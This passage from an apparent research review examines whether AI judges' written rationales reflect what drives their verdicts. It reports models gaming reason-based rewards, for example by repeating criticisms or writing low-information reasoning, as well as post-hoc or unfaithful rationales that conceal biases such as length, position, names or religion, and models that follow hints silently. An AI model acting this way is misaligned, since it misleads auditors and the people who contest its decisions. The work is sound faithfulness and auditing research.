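The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen3-8B picked the same winner in both orders 67.9% of the time before training and 81.4% afterwards. Sun and colleagues credit this to supervising the rationales, but they compare the trained judge with an untrained one, and the training also taught it to pick correct verdicts. Adding the 3,000 pairs of correct verdicts to Llama's training data gives a better comparison. This raised the share of RM-Bench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%.

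DECERT does not use human explanations, so its coverage score may reward a judge for discussing differences that GPT-4o-mini lists rather than those people find important. On 500 examples where people had identified the important differences, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of them, and only 32% of the differences it listed matched theirs. Even so, training raised the match between Llama's rationales and human reasons from 0.206 to 0.262 on a measure similar to Wang and colleagues' average precision.

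Sun and colleagues also tested whether rationales respond to evidence. In each of 1,000 pairs, they edited one answer to change an important fact about it, then checked whether the judge's assessment changed accordingly. Llama updated its assessment in 64.5% of pairs before training and 88.9% afterwards. The share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%.

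This shows that the rationales depend more on what the answers contain, but not that the verdicts depend on the rationales. A judge could choose by length and still describe the edited answer correctly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the judge actually decides.

### Whether the verdict still depends on the rationale

Wang and colleagues suggest that one-sided praise rises because the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it, which would be post-hoc justification. That is possible, but vague reasons can have other causes.

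A vague rationale may still be faithful. If a judge picks B because it is long and writes "B is more detailed", the rationale is poor, but it could be closer to what drove the verdict than a list of factual errors would be. Rewarding only the verdict could therefore make a judge's reasons less like human ones without making them less faithful.

The judge may also compare the answers carefully without writing the comparison down, since only the verdict is rewarded. The reasons it states would then be incomplete, but they could still have contributed to the verdict.

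Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the judge dropping laborious checks that correlate only weakly with the reward. However, their outcome reward doesn't penalize long rationales, so the effort a check takes doesn't explain why training would remove it. Training may also remove specific checks because they sometimes go wrong. A judge that miscounts the characters in an advertisement may reject the better answer as a result, whereas general praise carries no such risk. Training would then favour praise because the written checks had been affecting the verdicts, which is the opposite of post-hoc justification.

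None of these papers on training judges measures how far the verdict depends on the rationale. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, do measure this kind of dependence, but for answers to puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku, and rewarded only the final answer. They used two measures:

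- **Causal importance:** they cut the reasoning off after each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. A score of zero means that cutting the reasoning never changed the probability.
- **Sufficiency:** they removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer with and without the original question. If it did, the reasoning contained enough information by itself.

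Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The title's claim that outcome rewards offer no guarantee is well supported, although reasoning became less important on fewer than half of the tasks.

As a control, the researchers trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the version trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. Reasoning seems to have lost its influence mainly where the model didn't need it. Judges can often choose between two answers without written reasoning, so their reasoning could lose its influence too, but the puzzle results can't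 establish that it does.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model on a few examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 with 64 examples per task, compared with about 0.05 without examples, and accuracy was also higher. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same.

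In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the second remedy, arguing that a model can earn a reward for causal importance by writing reasoning with little information in it, so that its answer stays uncertain wherever the reasoning is cut off. When they trained Gemma-3-4B with this reward, its reasoning averaged 316 tokens and 31% of the steps were informative, compared with 1,890 tokens and 52% after outcome-only training. In the usual hint test, the model acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 10.7% of the time, down from 20.2% before training.

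Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the steps of the reasoning and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. A model trained with this measure as an extra reward acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answer. But it also followed hints more often, at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 10.6% for the untrained model. Multiplying each model's average rate of following hints by the average share it left unacknowledged gives a rough estimate of how often it followed a hint silently. The estimate rises from about 8% of all hinted questions before CRoS training to about 14% after it, despite the higher acknowledgement rate.

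Shuffling is also a better test of a calculation than of a judge's rationale. The steps of a calculation depend on one another, but a judge's reasons are often a list of separate points. If a judge weighs a missing product name, a broken length limit and an unsuitable tone, reordering them may not change the verdict, even if all three affected it.

Replacing the rationale would be a more direct test. Researchers could give a judge rationales for the other answer, both before and after outcome-only training, and count how many of 100 verdicts change. If 60 change before training and only 20 change afterwards, the written reasons have lost influence. If 60 still change afterwards, the reasons have become vaguer but no less influential. The inserted rationales would have to be the same both times, since a specific argument might be more persuasive than a vague one.

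### Rewarding the reasons people give

A reward for human-like reasons has a different weakness, which is that it can favor an unfaithful rationale over a faithful one. In the advertising example, suppose the emoji led the judge to pick B. The judgment that says so is faithful, but its advantage under the combined reward is −0.58. Another judgment that chose B because of the emoji but listed the expert's reasons would get +1.73.

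*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in rewards for reasoning generally. When an evaluator rewards plausible reasoning, a model learns to produce plausible reasoning whether or not it matches the model's underlying computation.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge's verdicts became inconsistent with its own reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the reward had to include the outcome. They give no figures, but the failure shows that a judge can optimise for the reasons people give without basing its verdict on them. Multiplying the rationale reward by the outcome removes the incentive to give a wrong verdict after good reasons, but it doesn't ensure that a correct verdict comes from those reasons, because the judge earns the full reward whenever both are right.

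Judges also raised their scores in two cruder ways, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When the reward counted only how many human points a critique covered, the judge wrote too many criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched criticisms, but late in training the judge began repeating the same ones, and the matching model gave it credit for the repeats. Average precision leaves some room for excessive criticisms, because extra reasons at the end of the list never lower the score.

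That paper also rewards only the critiques, not the reasoning before them. A judge could settle on its verdict in that earlier reasoning and then write a critique that resembles a human one.

Rationales might be more faithful if the reward model had better evidence about what drove the decision. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) studies models that solve a task correctly but misrepresent how they did it. The researchers gave the reward model extra information about what had influenced the answer, so that it could detect explanations that didn't match. This reduced misleading explanations in two controlled settings, one involving social biases and the other protected information that had leaked into the prompt. In both, the researchers knew which influence to look for, but developers training an ordinary judge often would not.

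The accuracy gained by rewarding rationales doesn't prove that verdicts depend on the written reasons either. To earn the reward for human-like reasons, a judge has to notice faults such as a missing product name or a broken limit, and it may well use them in its verdict. The gain in accuracy is some evidence that it does. But practice at finding specific faults could also improve the judge's internal assessment of the answers, which would make its verdicts more accurate even if they didn't depend on the written reasons.

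### The case for outcome-only training

Outcome-only training needs only preference labels, which developers already have in large numbers, and checking a verdict against a label is quick. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scoring outcomes for a judge with 7 billion parameters took 2 seconds per training step, while scoring that also compared the judge's critiques with human ones took 113 seconds. A whole step took 156 seconds with outcome-only training and 289 with the critique comparison, or 196 when the researchers ran some of the work in parallel. The critique comparison also required paid access to an outside model.

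In the same paper, outcome-only training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 52.1% to 61.6%. Adding rewards based on human critiques raised it to 63.4%, calculated from the individual benchmark results (the paper prints a slightly higher average). More than four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came without any reward for the reasons.

For a developer who uses only the labels, that may be a reasonable trade-off, although a model trained with Lai and colleagues' smaller outcome-only judge was slightly worse than one trained with the untrained judge. The same paper shows both the accuracy gain and the harm to the rationales. The outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for the judge that also learned from human critiques, and it relied more on general words such as "comprehensive"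 and "clear".

Leaving the rationale out of the reward may also make it more faithful, because the judge isn't penalized for admitting to a bad reason. Chua and Evans suggested this to explain why reasoning models acknowledged cues more often than ordinary models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on outcomes do better on tests of cue acknowledgement than models trained with rewards that grade the reasoning, though it calls such tests a narrow measure. In one experiment it describes, outcome-based training improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement levelled off well before the model's reasoning became reliable.

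## Rationales as audit records

People and programs may later read a judge's rationales as a record of the reasons for its verdicts, regardless of how training has affected those rationales. This record is most useful when it helps readers catch wrong verdicts, where the stated reasons are most likely to matter.

### Who reads a stored rationale

Staff at an AI company may read a sample of rationales before they use a judge's labels for training. If the judge favours padded answers but calls them "more thorough", every rationale the staff read gives an acceptable reason, so they approve the labels. The model trained on those labels then learns to pad its answers. Staff can detect the bias only by comparing how often long and short answers win.

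A student who contests an automated grade may see only one rationale and can dispute only the reasons it gives. Suppose an AI judge marks an essay down because of the student's name but writes that the argument lacks evidence. The student will spend the appeal pointing to evidence in the essay. Even if the appeal succeeds, the judge will still mark down the next student with a similar name.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets Article 13 of the EU's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to give explanations that let people understand and contest decisions, and argues that the quality of these explanations matters as well as their presence. The paper gives August 2026 as the expected start of full enforcement, but according to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.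 The paper's main concern is whether explanations are equally informative for different groups of people. An unfaithful rationale could be very informative in that sense and still leave the student unable to contest the real reasons for the decision.

A second model can screen far more rationales than people can and flag those that look unsound. But if it sees only the rationales, it will miss what human reviewers missed, and a rationale may also persuade it that a wrong verdict is right. The screen would then remove poorly argued verdicts but keep wrong ones that come with convincing rationales.

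### Treating reasoning text as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision unless someone verifies the chain by other means.

Barez and colleagues first published the paper in 2025 and revised it in November 2026. In both versions, they count how often researchers rely on reasoning text to explain models, using 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. In the 2025 version, they counted 244 that presented chain of thought as a way to make their systems interpretable.

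The revision identifies which of a paper's claims would be false if the reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. It counts 217 papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail in that case. Of these, 31 relied on the reasoning for purposes such as monitoring, auditing or justifying deployment. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37).

Even the stricter count is probably too high. When a person classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted. If the sample contained a typical number of counted papers, about 22, GPT-4o was wrong about nearly half of them. Most of the 10 used reasoning in their methods, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it explained the model. The true share may be closer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers.

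The paper is most useful to an auditor for its account of which failures are visible in the text. A reader can notice when a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. An auditor can discover that a hint drove the answer only by changing the input and running the model again. A shortcut behind coherent steps may be visible only in the model's activations. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 digit by digit, but its activations showed that it had also used something like a lookup table.

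### What a reader can still learn

The best reply to Barez and colleagues is that an incomplete explanation can still help a reader. They partly agree, since they recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring. A reader can check the claims in a stored rationale against the answers. The rationale may also contradict the verdict, as when the judge described earlier confirmed that a database transfer had succeeded and then gave the work a failing verdict. Sometimes it states a bad reason, such as deferring to the majority.

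In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among candidates with short profiles, then name one they had ruled out and identify what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. A reviewer with the profiles could catch these errors without running the model again.

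Rastogi also tested whether adding a fact that really was missing would change the choice. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. It switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, but not when the added sentence was irrelevant.

Results across many cases were mixed. When added to the rejected candidate, the relevant sentence had clearly more effect than the irrelevant one in only one of three versions of the experiment. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to one the model hadn't mentioned. A stated complaint may therefore be a better guide to which losing candidate an edit could make the winner than to which edit would work.

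Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide broader evidence that explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. They had 18 models make and explain two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

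gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of their errors. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, so they seem to contain information that an outsider could not easily infer.

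However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The first explanation sounds like a general rule, and an auditor who saw only that case would have no reason to doubt it.

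### Plausible reasons can mislead the reader

A model that screens rationales sees a conclusion together with an argument for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked fourteen AI judges that can read images to decide whether answers to questions about an image were right. In the main test, 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. The judges saw each answer both alone and with several kinds of supporting explanation, including arguments that used specific persuasion techniques.

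| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when given a plausible explanation, and deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. Because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, their average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its screening model was catching fewer errors.

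The content of the explanation mattered. Of the wrong answers that a judge found "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% when given a plausible explanation and 10% when the explanation was empty filler. Two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when given explanations.

Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges to decide conservatively. This helped on average, but the change in how often the judges rejected wrong answers ranged from a 22.7-point rise in one model to a 1-point fall in another. Having the judges answer the question themselves first also helped on average. The explanations in these tests supported answers rather than verdicts, so the effect on a model that screens rationales could be larger or smaller. A cautious developer could still have the screening model decide the case before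 it reads the rationale.

Arguments can mislead people too, and the reasons people then give may not reveal it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or unnecessary words. They did this about equally often for each side. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

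Of the 196 people who read a manipulated debate and explained their verdict, 121 (62%) sided with the manipulated debater. Roughly half would have done so if the rewriting had no effect. The rate was similar whatever reason they gave:

- 69% among people who cited physical evidence
- 67% among those who cited a suspect's opportunity to commit the crime
- 62% among those who cited suspicious behaviour

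People who cited inconsistencies may be an exception, since only two of eight sided with the manipulated debater, but eight is too few to tell.

One participant said a side was more persuasive because it pointed out that a suspect's baggy suit had large pockets. The researchers had also made that side wordier. The pockets may well have contributed to the verdict, but the explanation doesn't show whether the extra words did too. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary arguments would probably have a smaller effect.

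### Searching for factors that rationales leave out

An auditor who tests for length and position may miss an influence that nobody thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. Their method works without access to the model's weights:

1. **Propose factors.** The researchers group similar cases and show 30 of them to a language model, which proposes details that might affect decisions. It does not see how the model under test decided.
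2. **Vary them.** For each detail, a language model writes two versions of a case, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes it or plays it down. A further check discards details whose two versions differ in other ways. It removed 42% of the candidates.
3. **Test the effect.** The model under test decides both versions of each case. If the detail has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The researchers test many details at once, so they require stronger evidence for each. They start with a small batch of cases and stop early if a result is already clear or looks hopeless.
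4. **Check the reasoning.** For each changed decision, a language model checks whether either chain of thought gives the detail as a reason. Repeating the detail is not enough. If more than 30% of the changed decisions cite it, the researchers drop it from the results.

The last step includes only changed decisions. This avoids the problem with the label-swap experiments, whose published acknowledgement rates include pairs that the labels did not affect.

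Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The method found biases that other researchers had previously identified by hand, such as gender and race, as well as some new ones. These are a few of the results:

| Decision | Detail that raised the acceptance rate | Model | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Ability in Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
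| Loan | Better English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loan | More formal writing | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loan | Minority religion instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| University place | Female applicant instead of male | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the loan decisions that changed when the applicant's religion changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting one, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio when approving the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these rationales might accept it.

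The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not. Formal writing, for instance, might be a legitimate consideration in some decisions. They also warn that the direction of an effect could partly reflect other differences between the two versions.

To test the method, they instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular details, either secretly or openly. It detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones.

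The filter can miss a factor that influenced a model's decision if the model mentions the factor only to dismiss it, because the method counts a dismissal as a citation. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted demographic details and called them irrelevant. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The 30% threshold also removes a factor cited in 31% of changed decisions, even though the other 69% omit it. For an audit, the acknowledgement rate itself would be more useful than a pass or fail.

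These models decided on applications instead of comparing answers. *BiasScope* (2026) automated the search for unknown biases in AI judges themselves and used the results to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which even powerful models made many errors. An auditor could combine such a search with the fourth step above to learn which of a judge's biases its rationales leave out. An automated search covers only the factors its model proposes, so experts should be able to add their own.

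### What to store beside the rationale

A rationale can't show what would have changed the verdict. A useful audit record would therefore include the verdicts the judge gave when its input was changed in some standard ways, and enough detail for someone to test other changes later.

| Item in the record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Judge version, provider and sampling settings | Whether a later run uses the same judge |
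| Full prompt, with both answers in the order shown and any labels | Which influences the judge could have seen |
| Everything the judge wrote, in order | Whether the reasons came before the verdict, and whether the reasoning contains admissions that the final text leaves out |
| Verdicts in both orders | Whether the winner depended on position |
| Repeat runs on a sample | How often verdicts change by chance |
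| Label and padding tests on a sample | How much labels and length affect this judge |
| Any adjustment after the verdict | Whether the stored label or reward reflects the judge's own choice |

The label tests are necessary because rationales rarely mention the labels that change verdicts. The provider also matters because the same model can give different verdicts when another company runs it.

Repeat runs also show how much the rationales vary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because both a model's answers and its explanations can change between runs. A stored rationale may be one of several that the judge would have written for that pair.

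Most of these tests require few extra runs. Judging 100,000 pairs in both orders takes 200,000 runs, twice as many as judging them once. For a sample of 500 pairs, a developer would need 500 repeat runs, 1,000 runs with the labels assigned each way, and 1,000 runs with each answer padded in turn. These 2,500 runs would add just over 1% to the 200,000. The developer would have to repeat the sample tests after changing the judge or the prompt, because the old results might no longer apply.

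Neither locked evidence notes nor an activation-based predictor would establish what changed a particular verdict. The notes would give an auditor more claims to check, and the predictor could help the auditor choose which cases to run again.

### Reading rationales and rerunning cases

In a hypothetical example, a company has stored 200 comparisons in which the longer answer won. Reviewers check each rationale against the two answers. They find 12 rationales that contain a false claim or contradict the verdict, accept the other 188, and report that 94% are sound.

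An auditor then runs the same 200 cases again with four treatments:

| Treatment | Winner changes | Stored rationales for those cases that cite the factor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | – |
| Reword the winning answer, keeping its length | 12 | – |
| Remove repetition from the winning answer | 52 | 1 |
| Swap the order of the answers | 30 | 0 |

Removing repetition changed 52 verdicts, 40 more than the 12 that rewording changed, so padding decided about a fifth of the cases. Swapping the order changed 30 verdicts, 22 more than the 8 that changed when the original prompt was repeated. The reviewers had accepted the rationales for 49 of the 52 verdicts that changed when repetition was removed. They had read carefully, but those rationales contained nothing false or inconsistent enough to reject.

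The reviewers also found problems that the auditor missed. Of the 12 rationales they rejected, 7 belonged to verdicts that stayed the same under every treatment, but in which the judge had misstated something about the answers. These errors matter to anyone who uses the rationale as feedback, such as a writer who wants to improve the losing answer.

The auditor's figures don't identify which verdicts depended on padding, since about 12 of the 52 might have changed after any rewording. Someone who contests a single decision needs many runs of that case. Suppose the judge fails the student's essay in 16 of 20 runs with the student's own name and in 6 of 20 with a different name. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the name very probably affected the grade, even though the stored rationale mentions only a lack of evidence. The school can run this test only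 if it kept the prompt and can still use the same version of the judge.
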